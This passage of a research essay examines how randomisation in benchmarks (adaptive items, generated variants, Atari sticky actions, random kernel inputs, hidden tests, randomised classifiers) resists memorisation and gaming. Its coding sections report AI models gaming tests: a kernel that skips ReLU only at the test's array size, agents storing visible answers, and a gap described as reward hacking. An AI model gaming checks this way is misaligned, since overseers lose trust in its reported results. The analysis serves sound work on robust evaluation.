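The first measure is the average difference between a model's rank on one benchmark and its rank on another benchmark of the same ability. Most of the improvement on this measure came from item response theory, while the reduction in fluctuation came mostly from the choice of items. Adaptive selection also avoided faulty questions. On average, a random set of 100 MMLU items contained 0.75 with a wrong official answer, and an adaptive set contained 0.01. Such items tend to have low discrimination, so the program rarely selects them.

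Adaptive selection is nearly the opposite of dither, which must be independent of the signal, because an adaptive program deliberately matches the difficulty of its questions to the model's ability. Strong and weak models then both answer about half of their questions correctly, so the share of correct answers reveals little about their ability. The result depends on the recorded difficulties, and errors in them do not average out. Hofmann and colleagues point out that questions that none of the 102 original models could answer all have the same maximum difficulty. The method therefore can't distinguish well between new models that are better than all 102, and its parameters need regular updates.

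Choosing the most informative item also makes the test predictable. Fluid Benchmarking always starts with the same question. The second question depends only on whether the model passed the first, so there are at most two possible second questions and four possible third questions. The first five questions therefore come from at most 31 items, however large the benchmark is. Anyone with the program and the item parameters can work out the rest, much as anyone with the seed can reproduce a pseudo-random sequence.

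A model that answers every question correctly always gets the same sequence of questions. To get the highest possible result on a 100-item version of MMLU, someone would therefore need to teach the model only 100 answers, about 0.7% of the benchmark. If the questions were drawn at random instead, those answers would add less than half a percentage point to the expected score of a model that otherwise scored 50%. The predictability would matter on a public leaderboard, but it does little harm in the setting that Hofmann and colleagues had in mind, where developers monitor their own models during training and have no reason to cheat.

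ATLAS, the system of Li, Tang and colleagues, is less predictable, because after a fixed first question it chooses at random among the five most informative items. It also varies the length of the test, stopping once the estimate is precise enough. The table compares the reported overlap between tests, at the strictest precision setting, with the approximate overlap if the program chose all items at random. (GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems.)

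| Benchmark | Items in pool | Average test length | Overlap with random choice | Reported overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 5,600 | 41 | 0.7% | 11.3% |
| GSM8K | 1,307 | 70 | 5.4% | 21.3% |
| WinoGrande | 1,046 | 70 | 6.7% | 18.2% |
| ARC | 842 | 89 | 10.6% | 19.2% |
| TruthfulQA | 628 | 48 | 7.6% | 17.3% |

Li, Tang and colleagues call the overlap modest. It is far below the 100% of a fixed test, but on HellaSwag it is about 15 times what random selection would give. The gain in precision also varies. On HellaSwag, 41 adaptive items estimated ability better than 100 random ones. On GSM8K, 100 random items predicted the share of correct answers on the full benchmark with an average error of 2.6 points, compared with 3.9 points for ATLAS with 70 items.

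The recorded parameters also go out of date. When Li, Tang and colleagues estimated them from models released before May 2024 and tested later models on ARC, the average error in ability rose from 0.084 to 0.126. If the most informative items leak, their recorded difficulties will be wrong for any model that has seen them. Parupudi found that highly discriminating items, which best separate strong models from weak ones, are somewhat more sensitive to the harness.

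### Generated variants

A tester can write templates and have a program fill in the details for each test, instead of protecting a pool of finished questions. A template for the problem "Anna buys 6 boxes of 12 eggs and breaks 5. How many are left?" would treat the name and the three numbers as variables. In a version where Omar buys 4 boxes of 10 eggs and breaks 3, the answer is 37, so having memorised the original answer, 67, does not help a model.

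The best-known example is GSM-Symbolic, for which Mirzadeh and colleagues made 50 variants of each of 100 GSM8K problems. They tested 25 models, found that accuracy fell on the variants, and concluded that the models lacked genuine reasoning ability. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the experiment with 20 of the models and found a statistically significant change in only eight.

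The main difference is how they treated the variants. A model that misunderstands a problem may fail all 50 versions of it, so the versions are not independent evidence. Długosz and colleagues therefore gave each template its own baseline difficulty. This makes the test more cautious. With only 100 templates, it could easily miss a small drop, so their result does not show that the other 12 models were unaffected.

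They also found that the variants contained larger numbers than the originals. After they accounted for the size of the numbers, the change was no longer significant in four of the eight remaining models. The random numbers had made the problems harder on average, which created a new offset that lowered scores on the variants. Contamination raises scores on the originals, so the gap between original and variant scores combines the two effects. Generating more variants from the same templates doesn't separate them. A tester would have to match the range of numbers to the originals or correct for the difference.

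Changing the wording of the examples also mattered. Five of the eight models showed no significant drop under any of four alternative prompts, which may mean that they had relied on familiar phrasing or were unusually sensitive to format. All 20 models were open-weight and had fewer than 30 billion parameters, so the study provides little evidence about current frontier models.

Resampling names and numbers leaves the structure of a problem unchanged. *LPDS* (2026) describes the GSM-Symbolic templates as fixing the variables, the constraints and the step-by-step solution. The eggs problem, for example, always requires a multiplication followed by a subtraction. Suppose a model has memorised the solution steps for 20 of the 100 templates and would otherwise solve half of the problems. If it makes no arithmetic mistakes, it scores 60% on average on any new set of variants, the same as in the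 pool where it had memorised 20% of the answers. The extra 10 points count as ability if the test is meant to measure whether a model can carry out a known procedure, but as error if it is meant to measure whether the model can find one.

Changing other features of a question can show what a model relies on. Some versions of GSM-Symbolic add an irrelevant clause, which lowered accuracy by up to 65%, according to *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026). *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) tried distractions of varying strength on the same 100 problems, and GPT-4o mini was the only model tested whose performance collapsed. Adding distractions changes the task, so these tests measure resistance to distraction and do not average out the effect of memorising the original question.

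A successor, *GSM-SEM* (2026), changes the story of each problem rather than mainly the names and numbers, which guards against models that recognise a problem by its setting. But if a variant keeps the original numbers and calculation, its answer is also unchanged, and a model that matches the variant to the original problem could still recall that answer. Changing the numbers as well would address this, although the solution steps would stay the same.

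The number of possible variants is therefore a poor measure of how much a generator protects a test. *LPDS* lengthened the lists of names and objects in the GSM-Symbolic templates, which multiplies the possible questions without adding a new kind of problem. *Learning Stratified Policies for Inference-Time Objectives* (2026) uses a version of the generator from Reasoning Gym, a public software library. Developers can use the same library to train a model on as many variants as they like, and the test will then contain numbers that are new to the model but no new templates.

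## Randomness inside the task: game environments and code tests

A video game can keep introducing randomness while the model plays, whereas a generated variant of a question is fixed once the model sees it. Researchers first studied the effect of randomness during play on the Atari 2600, a 1970s home games console. Similar problems arose later, when testers began using random inputs to check programs that models had written.

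### Atari games without chance

The Arcade Learning Environment, introduced in 2013, lets AI systems play dozens of Atari games through an emulator. The Atari console had no built-in source of random numbers. *The Impact of Determinism on Learning Atari 2600 Games* (Hausknecht and Stone, 2015) explains how programmers made games vary without one. Some games computed random numbers from a fixed seed and moved on to the next number every frame (a sixtieth of a second), even on the title screen. People never take exactly the same time to start playing, so they unknowingly randomised the game.

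If an agent starts a game on the same frame every time, the same button presses always produce the same game. An agent that has found a good sequence of presses can replay it for the same score without looking at the screen, and rerunning the test will not show that it is doing so.

In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2018), Machado, Bellemare and colleagues describe the Brute, an algorithm that some of them designed to exploit determinism in games. It stores every sequence of actions and screens it has met as a tree. Because the game is deterministic, the Brute needs to visit a branch only once to record exactly how many points it brings. It follows the best path found so far and occasionally tries a random action in search of a better one. It learns nothing general about the game, and treats a familiar position as new if it arrives there by a different route. Yet in a 2015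 comparison it beat the best learning method of the time in 45 of 55 games.

### Random starts, random actions and repeated actions

Hausknecht and Stone proposed a criterion for choosing how to randomise the games. Good randomness should lower the scores of an agent that memorises and leave the scores of a robust agent alone. They had one agent of each kind, both from the same evolutionary method. The memorising agent had evolved in deterministic games, and the robust one in games where 0.5% of its actions were random. They tried three kinds of randomness on 61 games:

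| Kind of randomness | What happens | Memorising agent | Robust agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random start | The agent does nothing for the first 0 to 499 frames | Score changed in 60 games | Large loss |
| Random actions | A random action sometimes replaces the agent's choice | Large loss, even at a rate of 0.5% | Some loss |
| Repeated actions | The agent's last action sometimes lasts an extra frame | Large loss | Very little loss |

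Repeated actions met the criterion best, and the game Q\*bert may show why. The player hops around a pyramid and loses a life by hopping over the edge. A random action can cause that hop however well the agent plays, whereas repeating the previous action for an extra frame usually only delays the next one.

The evidence is thin, since it comes from only one agent of each kind and a single evaluation of each setting across the games. Repeated actions have no effect on an agent that presses the same button throughout.

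Audio engineers choose triangular dither by a similar standard, but they can prove it works for every signal. Hausknecht and Stone's criterion requires agents already known to be memorising or robust, and the result may not hold for other agents.

### Sticky actions

Machado and colleagues made repeated actions part of the Arcade Learning Environment, under the name sticky actions. If the agent chooses action a in frame t, the emulator executes

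A_t = a with probability 0.75, or A_{t−1} with probability 0.25

where A_{t−1} is the action that it executed in the frame before. The old action lasts for exactly k extra frames with probability 0.25^k × 0.75, which gives an average delay of a third of a frame, or about six thousandths of a second.

This small delay is enough to ruin a memorised sequence. Every change of button has a 25% chance of coming late, so a sequence with 20 changes has about a 0.3% chance (0.75²⁰) of running exactly on time. A late press can also alter everything that follows in the game, whereas a quantizer does not carry deviations forward. An agent that watches the screen can correct for these deviations.

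Machado and colleagues compared the Brute with two learning methods, DQN, which trains a neural network on the screen images, and a version of Sarsa, an older method, that used hand-designed features. Each algorithm played 50 million frames per game. The table gives average scores over the last 100 rounds, first without sticky actions and then with them:

| Game | The Brute | Sarsa | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|
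| Asterix | 6,909 → 308 | 4,173 → 3,411 | 3,501 → 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 → 428 | 2,098 → 1,851 | 4,687 → 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 → 0.0 | 32.1 → 31.8 | 32.2 → 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 → 81 | 1,340 → 1,204 | 1,397 → 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 → 148 | 723 → 583 | 673 → 687 |

The Brute led on Asterix and Space Invaders without sticky actions, but came last in all five games when they were added. This happened even though it was also trained with sticky actions, and this version estimated the probability of each outcome.

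Machado and colleagues conclude that sticky actions substantially affected only the Brute. That is fair for DQN, but Sarsa's score fell 18% on Asterix and 19% on Space Invaders, more than the variation between its 24 trials can explain. Sticky actions therefore satisfy Hausknecht and Stone's criterion only approximately. *Dopamine* (2018), which describes a software framework for such experiments, also reports that sticky actions usually lower scores, although Rainbow, a later algorithm, still outscored DQN.

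Slightly unreliable controls make a game slightly harder. As in nonsubtractive dither, the noise stays in the result, and playing more rounds does not recover the score the agent would have had with reliable controls. *First return, then explore* (2020) argues that this is acceptable because Atari made the games for people, so scores competitive with human ones should still be possible.

### Why random starts were not enough

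Before sticky actions, many researchers relied on random starts, and usually let the agent do nothing for between 0 and 30 frames. As *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience* (2021) points out, this randomises over a fixed number of starting conditions. There are 31 possible delays, and after the delay the game is deterministic again. (In Freeway, the delay has no effect at all.)

According to Machado and colleagues, methods like the Brute still perform well under random starts. The Brute's tree includes the screens it has seen, so it can recognise each starting position and learn a separate sequence of actions for it. Sticky actions create far too many cases for this to work. If a player changes button 100 times in a game and each change can be on time or late, there are more than 10³⁰ combinations.

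Hausknecht and Stone's memorising agent did badly under random starts because it had evolved with a single start and encountered the others only in the test. The same randomness can therefore lower the score of an agent that hasn't trained with it without lowering the score of one that has.

Other researchers began each round from a position in a recorded human game. These positions differ more from one another, but they change what the score means. A full game of Pong is worth up to 21 points, and an agent that starts partway through can't reach that total.

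### Random inputs for programs

If a test's inputs never change, an AI-written program can pass by storing the right outputs, much as the Brute stores button presses. Testers therefore often generate inputs at random.

*KernelBench* (2025) uses this method for GPU kernels, small programs that run on graphics processors. The model is given a calculation written with PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library, and must write a faster program that produces the same results. The harness runs both on five random inputs and compares the outputs.

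If a fault shows up on a share q of random inputs, the probability that n inputs all miss it is

(1 − q)ⁿ

If q, the chance that a random input exposes the fault, is 10%, five inputs miss the fault 59% of the time, and 100 inputs almost never do. If q is zero because none of the inputs the test can generate trigger the fault, no number of them will find it. A tester needs only one failure, whereas an engineer using dither needs the right average.

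In a trial with 100 generated kernels, testing each one on five inputs gave the same verdicts as testing it on 100. Fifty kernels were right every time, 19 gave wrong values every time, and the rest failed in other ways, such as not compiling. *MultiKernelBench* (2025) reproduced this result on two other platforms. Each input contains many random numbers, so a fault that affects even a small share of them will show up immediately. The agreement justifies using five inputs, but it is not evidence that the inputs come from a suitable distribution.

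*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) found KernelBench tasks in which the usual random inputs had no effect on the answer. One calculation subtracts 2 from each number and then applies ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. For inputs between 0 and 1, the result is always zero, so a program that returns zeros passes every such test. When the researchers added tests aimed at suspected flaws, they found that the benchmark had overestimated the share of correct kernels by 31%.

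### Inputs that were never negative

Frontier models have learned to use such gaps. In *KernelBench-Verified*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on KernelBench, whose standard inputs are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The prompt gave the models the code that generated the inputs, which showed that no input would be negative.

One task was to apply ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged, to an array. GPT-5.5 wrote a program that returned the array unchanged whenever it had the size used in the test. The standard harness accepted the program as correct and recorded it as 374 times faster than PyTorch. A single test array held 1.6 billion random numbers, but none were negative, so none could expose the shortcut. If the range had been −1 to 1, about half of them would have exposed it.

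The distribution of the noise also matters more than the number of readings in dither. Dither half a step wide fails Schuchman's condition no matter how many readings the engineer takes. KernelBench's inputs similarly left out half of the number line.

The model needed only the range of the numbers and did not have to predict any individual one. An engineer can publish the distribution of dither that meets Schuchman's condition without weakening the guarantee, as long as the individual values stay independent of the signal. If a test works only while its input distribution is secret, the distribution probably omits something important.

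Zhang and colleagues added hidden tests that multiplied the standard inputs by 3, by 0.01 and by −1. On 35 of the 250 problems, at least one model produced a program that passed the standard test but failed a hidden one. Reversing the signs exposed the most failures. Some failures came from formulas that became inaccurate for very large or very small numbers, rather than from shortcuts. Because the three multipliers are fixed, the improvement came from covering more kinds of input, not from extra randomness.

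All these tests used the same array size. A tester who had randomised only the size would have missed the ReLU shortcut, because the program did a genuine calculation for every other size.

### Shortcuts that survived

Zhang and colleagues then looked at 453 programs that had passed the hidden tests and were faster than PyTorch. Two language models read the code, and both flagged the same six programs. After checking these by hand, the researchers judged two to be legitimate and four to be shortcuts.

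In one of the four, randomness helped to hide the error. The task was to pair each of about a billion predictions with a label, calculate a penalty for each pair and return the average. The program used the wrong label for most predictions. But the predictions and labels were independent random numbers, so the average penalty was almost the same whichever label went with which prediction. Multiplying the inputs by a constant left them independent, so the hidden tests missed the error as well. Dither lets engineers average away an error that they want to remove, whereas here the averaging removed the evidence of a fault. (The fault itself may have been an ordinary mistake.)

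The researchers removed the input generator and the test settings from the prompts for these four problems and asked for new programs. None of the new programs contained the earlier shortcut. This is encouraging, but it covers only four problems, and a model may write a different program on a second attempt even with the same prompt. Hiding this information may also lead a model to write a slower kernel, because programmers legitimately use the exact size of an array to make kernels faster.

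### Choosing the distribution

In June 2026, two studies examined how the choice of random inputs affects which faults a test finds. In *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, Sarkar (2026) tested 24 kernels, 15 correct and nine with planted faults. Sarkar used seeded fuzzing, which runs code on many random inputs reproducible from a seed, and varied the sizes of the arrays as well as the numbers in them. The tests caught all nine faulty kernels and passed all 15 correct ones. Sarkar wrote the faults to match documented mistakes, so the result does not show how often models make them.

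One planted fault shows why input size matters. Graphics processors handle a row of numbers in blocks, and a program must ignore any unused places in the last block. The faulty program counted them as zeros. Rows of 256 numbers left no unused places, so the program gave correct results, but rows of three numbers exposed the fault. The program failed on 13 of 30 random inputs of mixed sizes. At that rate, a test with five such inputs would miss the fault about 6% of the time, but a test using only rows of 256 numbers would always miss it, however many inputs it had.

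Sarkar (2026), in *Test-Input Generation for Tensor Programs*, compared ways of drawing inputs, with ten faulty kernels and 16 correct ones. Each kernel ran eight times under each method. The results for five of the seven methods were:

| Inputs | Faulty runs caught | Correct runs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Regular sizes (128, 256 or 512) | 64% | 0% |
| Mixed sizes | 71% | 0% |
| Small, awkward sizes (1, 3 or 7) | 78% | 0% |
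| Mixed sizes, with 5% special values such as infinity | 94% | 73% |
| Mixed sizes, with many extreme or special values | 99% | 94% |

The last two methods look effective mainly because they reject almost everything. The checker counted any undefined result as a failure, even when the correct answer was also undefined. Small sizes were also not the best at exposing every fault. In one kernel, they exposed a missing scaling factor in 25% of runs, compared with 50% for mixed sizes.

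Dither has to cover only one quantisation step, because the quantiser's error pattern repeats from step to step. A program has no repeating pattern and may fail on a single input out of billions. *KernelBench* notes that no general procedure can decide whether two programs always agree. Testers therefore have to choose inputs that are likely to expose faults.

Deliberately chosen inputs can also do better than random ones. *Measuring the Checker* (2026) planted thousands of small faults in programs for 235 problems. One random input and one chosen specially for each problem caught more of them than four fixed scalings of the standard input. A fuzzer that drew numbers of very different magnitudes caught 86.2% of the faults but rejected correct programs 107 times. However, the researchers used the planted faults to choose the special inputs, so these inputs may do less well against faults that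 nobody has thought of.

Recent benchmarks combine several kinds of input. *RESOLVE* (2026) draws inputs from ten families of distributions, partly because uniformly distributed numbers can leave branches of a program unused. *CompoundingKernel* (2026) reruns its best programs with 16 seeds, new array sizes and extreme values. *HPCAgent-Bench* (2026) varies both sizes and distributions. It uses one secret seed for practice scores and another for the final grade, so that a program cannot pass by storing the practice inputs.

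### Held-out tests

A tester can also hide a random part of a fixed set of tests. In *EVILGENIE*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave three coding agents 154 hard programming problems, along with test files that the agents could read and edit. For each problem, they held back a random 30% of the tests, up to ten. A program that only stores the visible answers should fail the hidden tests.

Fourteen programs passed every visible test but failed at least one hidden test. Seven had cheated, for example by storing answers, and three used heuristics that worked on many inputs but did not solve the problem in general. The other four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case. Three more heuristic programs passed all the tests, including the hidden ones. Gabor and colleagues conclude that hidden tests added little to what language models found by reading the code. On problems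 with clear specifications, GPT-5 as a judge raised one false alarm and, as far as the researchers know, missed nothing.

A random split gives the hidden tests the same distribution as the visible ones. The hidden tests can expose a program that depends on particular visible tests, but they often miss one that depends on what all the tests have in common. One heuristic in the study tried every possibility for small inputs and returned 0 for large ones, assuming that most of those answers were 0. If such a program is wrong on 5% of inputs in that distribution, it passes all of ten hidden tests about 60% of the time.

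Hidden tests of a different kind can reveal much more. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 larger programming tasks, such as building a database. The visible tests checked one feature at a time, while the hidden tests combined features that the specification already required. Agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but one agent, Claude Code, had a pass rate 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the hidden tests.

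Zhao and colleagues call this gap reward hacking, meaning that the agent pursued the score at the expense of the task. Some of the gap may instead come from agents that tried to do the task but wrote programs whose parts do not work together. The tasks were also much longer than those in *EVILGENIE*, so the different kind of hidden test may explain only part of the contrast.

### Flaws outside the random inputs

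Random inputs do not help if the fault lies in how the harness checks the output. Agarwal, Garg and Singhal (2026), in *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?*, found such a fault in KernelBench's tolerance, which is how far an output may differ from the correct answer to allow for rounding. At 16-bit precision the tolerance was 0.01. On four of the 60 problems they examined, every value in the correct output was smaller than that, so an array of zeros passed.

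One of the four problems turns each row of 393,216 numbers into shares that add up to 1. Each share is about 0.0000025 whatever random numbers go in, so changing the inputs does not fix the flaw. Agarwal and colleagues found two programs in their own results that had benefited from it. One wrote only 0.3% of its output and appeared to be 283 times faster than PyTorch.

Measuring the error relative to the size of the correct output fixes this, because an array of zeros then has an error of 100%. *HPCAgent-Bench* includes such a check.

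Zhang and colleagues found three other KernelBench problems in which the correct output is zero for every possible input. No input and no tolerance can distinguish a program that does the calculation from one that returns zeros, so they removed the problems.

Flaws in test design are common in agent benchmarks too. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, May 2026) reports an audit of ten popular agent benchmarks with BenchJack, an automated system that looks for ways to score without doing the task. The audit found 219 distinct flaws.

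## Test-takers who know how the test is randomised

A developer who knows the range of possible versions of a random test can prepare for it without knowing which version will come up. Musicians do not adapt their music to dither, and doing so would make no difference. Under Schuchman's condition, the average error is zero for every input, even one chosen after studying the dither's distribution. Someone would need to know the individual dither values in advance to choose an input that changes this average.

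Few benchmarks have such a guarantee. Sticky actions come close, since an algorithm failed under them even after training with them. But in general, preparing for the test changes how many points a regularity adds under each draw, so the average gain depends on how the developer prepared.

### Preparing for one of two forms

Suppose a test comes in two forms. Preparing a model for one form adds 10 points to its score on that form without improving its ability. The developer values the staff time and computing power this takes at 6 points, so the preparation is worthwhile only if it raises the score by more than 6 points.

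If the tester always uses the same form, the developer gains 10 points for a cost of 6 and prepares. If the tester tosses a fair coin after the preparation is over, the expected gain is

1/2 × 10 + 1/2 × 0 = 5

which is less than 6. The developer does better to leave the test alone, and the score is then accurate on both forms. Dither turns an error into noise, which takes many readings to average out. The coin prevents the error from arising, so a single test is enough.

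At a cost of 4, preparing for one form is still worthwhile. The model's score is then 10 points too high on that form and accurate on the other. In S(r) = T + O + E(r), the offset O is 5 points and E(r) is +5 or −5. Averaging over many tosses removes E(r) but leaves the score 5 points too high.

This assumes that the developer has time to prepare for only one form. If it can also prepare for the second, with further effort that it values at 4 points, it gains another 5 points on average, so it prepares for both. The offset then returns to 10, and the only effect of the coin toss is to double the developer's effort.

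| Cost of preparing for one form | Inflation if the form is fixed | Average inflation with a coin toss |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10 points | 0 | 0 |
| Between 5 and 10 points | 10 | 0 |
| Less than 5 points, time for one form | 10 | 5 |
| Less than 5 points, time for both forms | 10 | 10 |

When n forms are equally likely, preparing for one of them is worthwhile only if the developer values the effort at less than 10/n points. Twenty forms would therefore deter any developer who values the effort at more than half a point per form, provided that each form needs separate preparation. Variants of a mathematics problem that differ only in their numbers do not meet this condition, because the same steps solve them all.

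Preparing for every form can be legitimate. Jeremy Bentham argued in 1830 that civil service candidates who could not tell which part of a subject an examination would cover would have to study all of it. *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) traces the idea of deterring gaming through secrecy back to this passage. If the forms together cover the subject, a developer who prepares for all of them has taught the model the subject, and the extra points belong in T. Unlike dither, which leaves the signal unchanged, an unpredictable test can improve the ability it measures.

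### Publishing a mixture of rules

Economists and computer scientists study such reactions under the name strategic classification. In the standard model, a decision-maker such as a bank publishes its rule for accepting applicants. Each applicant sees the rule and may change their application, which takes money or effort. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (Podimata, 2025), a survey of the field, gives the example of people who open extra credit accounts to raise their credit score before applying for a loan. The standard model treats every such change as gaming, which leaves the applicant no more likely to repay. Other versions also allow for changes that make repayment more likely.

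Geary and Gouk (2026), in *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers*, let the decision-maker publish a probability distribution over several rules. It then draws a new rule from this distribution for every application. Applicants know the distribution, but not which rule they will face. If acceptance is worth +1 and rejection −1, an applicant with true features x submits the features z that maximise

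E[f(z)] − c(x, z)

where f(z) is the decision of the rule drawn, E is the average over the draw, and c(x, z) is the cost of changing x into z. Against a single rule, acceptance instead of rejection is a gain of 2, so a rejected applicant will pay any cost below 2. The decision-maker wants a low strategic risk, which is the share of applicants whom it misjudges after they have made their changes.

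The best mixture is never worse than the best single rule, because the decision-maker may give that single rule a probability of 1. This says nothing about other mixtures. For an even mixture of two rules f and f′, Geary and Gouk define

Λ = R(f) + R(f′) − 2R(mixture)

where R is the strategic risk when applicants respond to whatever the decision-maker has published. If f and f′ are both as good as any single rule, the mixture beats them whenever Λ is positive. Otherwise Λ must exceed the sum of the amounts by which their two risks exceed the lowest risk of any single rule.

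Geary and Gouk identify three ways in which a mixture reduces gaming. They call them dilution, deterrence and settling. The costs in this table are invented to illustrate each one:

| Mechanism | Applicant's situation | Facing one known rule | Facing an even mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dilution | Both rules reject. Passing either costs 0.6, passing both costs 2.5 | Pays 0.6 and gets in | Pays 0.6 to pass one rule and gets in half the time |
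| Deterrence | Both rules reject. Passing either costs 1.5, passing both costs 3 | Pays 1.5 and gets in | Changes nothing and never gets in |
| Settling | One rule accepts, the other rejects. Passing both costs 1.5 | Pays up to 1.5 if it is the rule that rejects | Changes nothing and gets in half the time |

In the deterrence example, passing one of the two rules raises the average outcome from −1 to 0, but this gain of 1 is less than the 1.5 given up to achieve it. Passing both would gain 2 but mean giving up 3. The developer who faced a coin toss and would have had to give up 6 points was in the same position. The developer who would have had to give up 4 points and had time for only one form is a case of dilution.

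The same mechanisms can harm qualified applicants. If a single rule wrongly rejects them, they can act to correct the mistake, but mixing rules may make this no longer worthwhile. For applicants in the same situation, mixing rules removes as many errors per unqualified person as it adds per qualified person. It therefore helps only if most of the people whose behaviour it changes are unqualified.

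### Simulated applicants

Geary and Gouk illustrate dilution with a cluster of unqualified applicants that has qualified ones on both sides. Each rule is a single cut-off, so it can accept only one side, and every unqualified applicant can cross it. The best single cut-off they report has a risk of 0.61. Choosing at random between two cut-offs, one on each side, with equal probability forces the unqualified applicants to choose a side and lowers the risk to 0.50. A bank that rejected everybody would do just as well, because the two groups are equally large.

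Their illustration of deterrence is more convincing. Qualified applicants form a disc, unqualified applicants form a ring around it, and the rules are parabolas that can point in any direction. Most unqualified applicants can get past any one parabola. With two parabolas at a suitable angle to each other, many of them could pass either one but not both, so they stay where they are. The risk falls from 0.43 to 0.34.

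Geary and Gouk then used three real datasets, on credit card fraud, financial distress among borrowers, and house prices. The rules were decision trees, which classify applicants through a series of yes-or-no questions, and a program calculated how each applicant would respond. Mixtures of two trees beat the best single tree only when the cost of gaming was intermediate. When the cost was very high, nobody gamed the rules, and when it was very low, everybody did and both methods did no better than guessing. The two-form example follows the same pattern. If the developer can prepare for both forms, randomising helps only at costs between 5 and 10 points.

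At the most favourable cost, the mixture raised accuracy by 13 percentage points on the fraud data, 8 on the borrower data and 15 on the house data. On the fraud data, Λ was 0.332 and the two trees' combined shortfall was 0.072. Half the difference is 0.13, which matches the measured gain. These figures somewhat overstate the method's benefit, because Geary and Gouk picked the cost with the largest gap out of 50 and report the gap on the same data. At one other cost, the mixture did worse than the single tree on the borrower data. The program had to combine two different trees that had done well on the training data, so it could not use the best one alone.

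Adding a third or fourth tree helped only modestly on the fraud data and sometimes lowered accuracy on the other two datasets. More variety in a test may therefore not always give more protection, especially if the additional forms measure the ability less well.

### A fresh draw or a hidden rule

A decision-maker could instead pick one rule and keep it secret. Applicants would again be uncertain, but they could learn the rule from its decisions. Geary and Gouk simulated this with six candidate trees. Applicants reported their results to a shared pool and revised their beliefs after each report, 5% of which were wrong.

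On the fraud data, a hidden tree at first did at least as well as the published mixture. Within about 100 reports, its accuracy had fallen below the mixture's, to the level it would have had if everyone knew the rule. On the other two datasets, secrecy gave the decision-maker a larger advantage at the start, but it disappeared in the same way as applicants pooled their reports, even though some trees behaved so similarly that nobody could be sure which was in use. Applicants who pool reports against a mixture can learn at most which rules are in it, and each new applicant still faces a new draw.

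The 20 Kaplan employees defeated the GRE's secrecy by pooling the questions they remembered from a secret stock that ETS seldom changed. A private benchmark that gives every model the same items relies on the same kind of secrecy.

Secrecy can also make decisions worse from the start. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, define the price of opacity as

err(f, f̂) − err(f, f)

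where f is the decision-maker's rule and f̂ is the applicants' estimate of it. The first term is the error rate when applicants respond to their estimate, and the second is the error rate when they respond to the rule itself. The price can be negative, in which case secrecy pays.

In the main experiments, which used 20,222 loan applications from the lending website Prosper, each simulated applicant learned from a sample of earlier decisions. Secrecy added about 9 percentage points to the error rate when the samples were small, and about 4 points even when each applicant had seen 4,096 decisions. In an artificial population, the increase began near 50 points and stayed around 30 after the applicants' estimates had become almost perfect.

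Such small misjudgements matter because applicants change only as much as they think they must. They gather just above the estimated cut-off, and if the true one is slightly higher, the rule rejects them all, including many who are qualified. A decision-maker who expects gaming sets a high cut-off and relies on qualified people to clear it, but they cannot do so reliably without knowing where it is. Applicants with few acquaintances to learn from do worst. In a benchmark, a newcomer who does not know which answer format the harness expects could lose points in the same way.

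The two studies disagree less than they seem to. Geary and Gouk chose each hidden rule to account for applicants' uncertainty about it, whereas the lender in Ghalme and colleagues' study set its rule as if everyone knew it. A tester who keeps a design secret therefore needs a good idea of what developers believe about it.

### Keeping the promise to randomise

*The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (Braverman and Garg, 2020) shows a weakness of random rules with a small example. Half of all applicants have a low score and are unqualified, and the rest have a high score and are qualified. An applicant gains 1 from being accepted and loses 0.5 by turning a low score into a high one. If the rule accepts only high scores, every unqualified applicant raises their score and gets in, so the rule is right about half the applicants. Accepting or rejecting everyone is no better.

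If the rule instead accepts every high score and a random half of the low ones, a higher score raises the chance of acceptance by 0.5. That equals what an applicant gives up to get the higher score, so nobody tries to. The rule correctly classifies all the qualified applicants and half of the others, for an accuracy of 75%.

But once nobody has changed their score, the decision-maker can see exactly who is qualified. It could break its promise, reject everyone with a low score and be right every time. If applicants expect this, they will raise their scores again, and accuracy will fall back to 50%. Braverman and Garg prove that, in their model, every random rule that is more accurate than all fixed ones gives the decision-maker this incentive to break its promise.

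Testers also have an incentive to stop randomising. If the coin toss has deterred every developer from preparing, both forms give accurate scores, and the tester might as well use whichever is cheaper to run. But when developers notice that the same form always comes up, they have a reason to prepare for it again. Geary and Gouk therefore suggest that random draws may need an audit or a public source of randomness to be credible.

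Braverman and Garg also propose adding noise to the information instead of the decision. They construct a case in which a fixed rule is more accurate when applied to a noisy version of each applicant's score than to the exact score. This is closer to dither, which is added to the signal before a fixed quantizer. It is also easier to stick to, because a decision-maker who never receives the exact score cannot use it.

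How well randomness deters gaming also depends on people's attitude to risk. Ederer and colleagues consider an employee with two tasks, one easier than the other. The employer wants both done but does not know which is easier. If the employee knows how much each task counts towards pay, they put too much effort into the easier one. The employer can instead commit to a coin toss that decides which task counts for more, and keep the result secret until the work is done. A risk-averse employee will then divide their effort more evenly, as insurance.

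The employer has to pay for this, because people want compensation for uncertain wages. Ederer and colleagues prove that some transparent scheme is better if the employee has no private knowledge of the tasks, if they mind risk too little to work on both, or if the employer does not care enough about balance. (They consider only pay that rises in proportion to measured results.)

The calculation for the two test forms assumed a developer who cares only about the expected score. A risk-averse developer would be easier to deter. But a developer whose model is 8 points behind the leader may care only about first place, and might well put in 6 points' worth of effort for a 50% chance of gaining 10.

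### When the test-taker knows the draw

All these benefits disappear if the test-taker learns the result of the random draw in time to use it. The tester can safely know the seed, as the receiver does in subtractive dither, but a test-taker who knows it is like a sender who can cancel the dither in advance.

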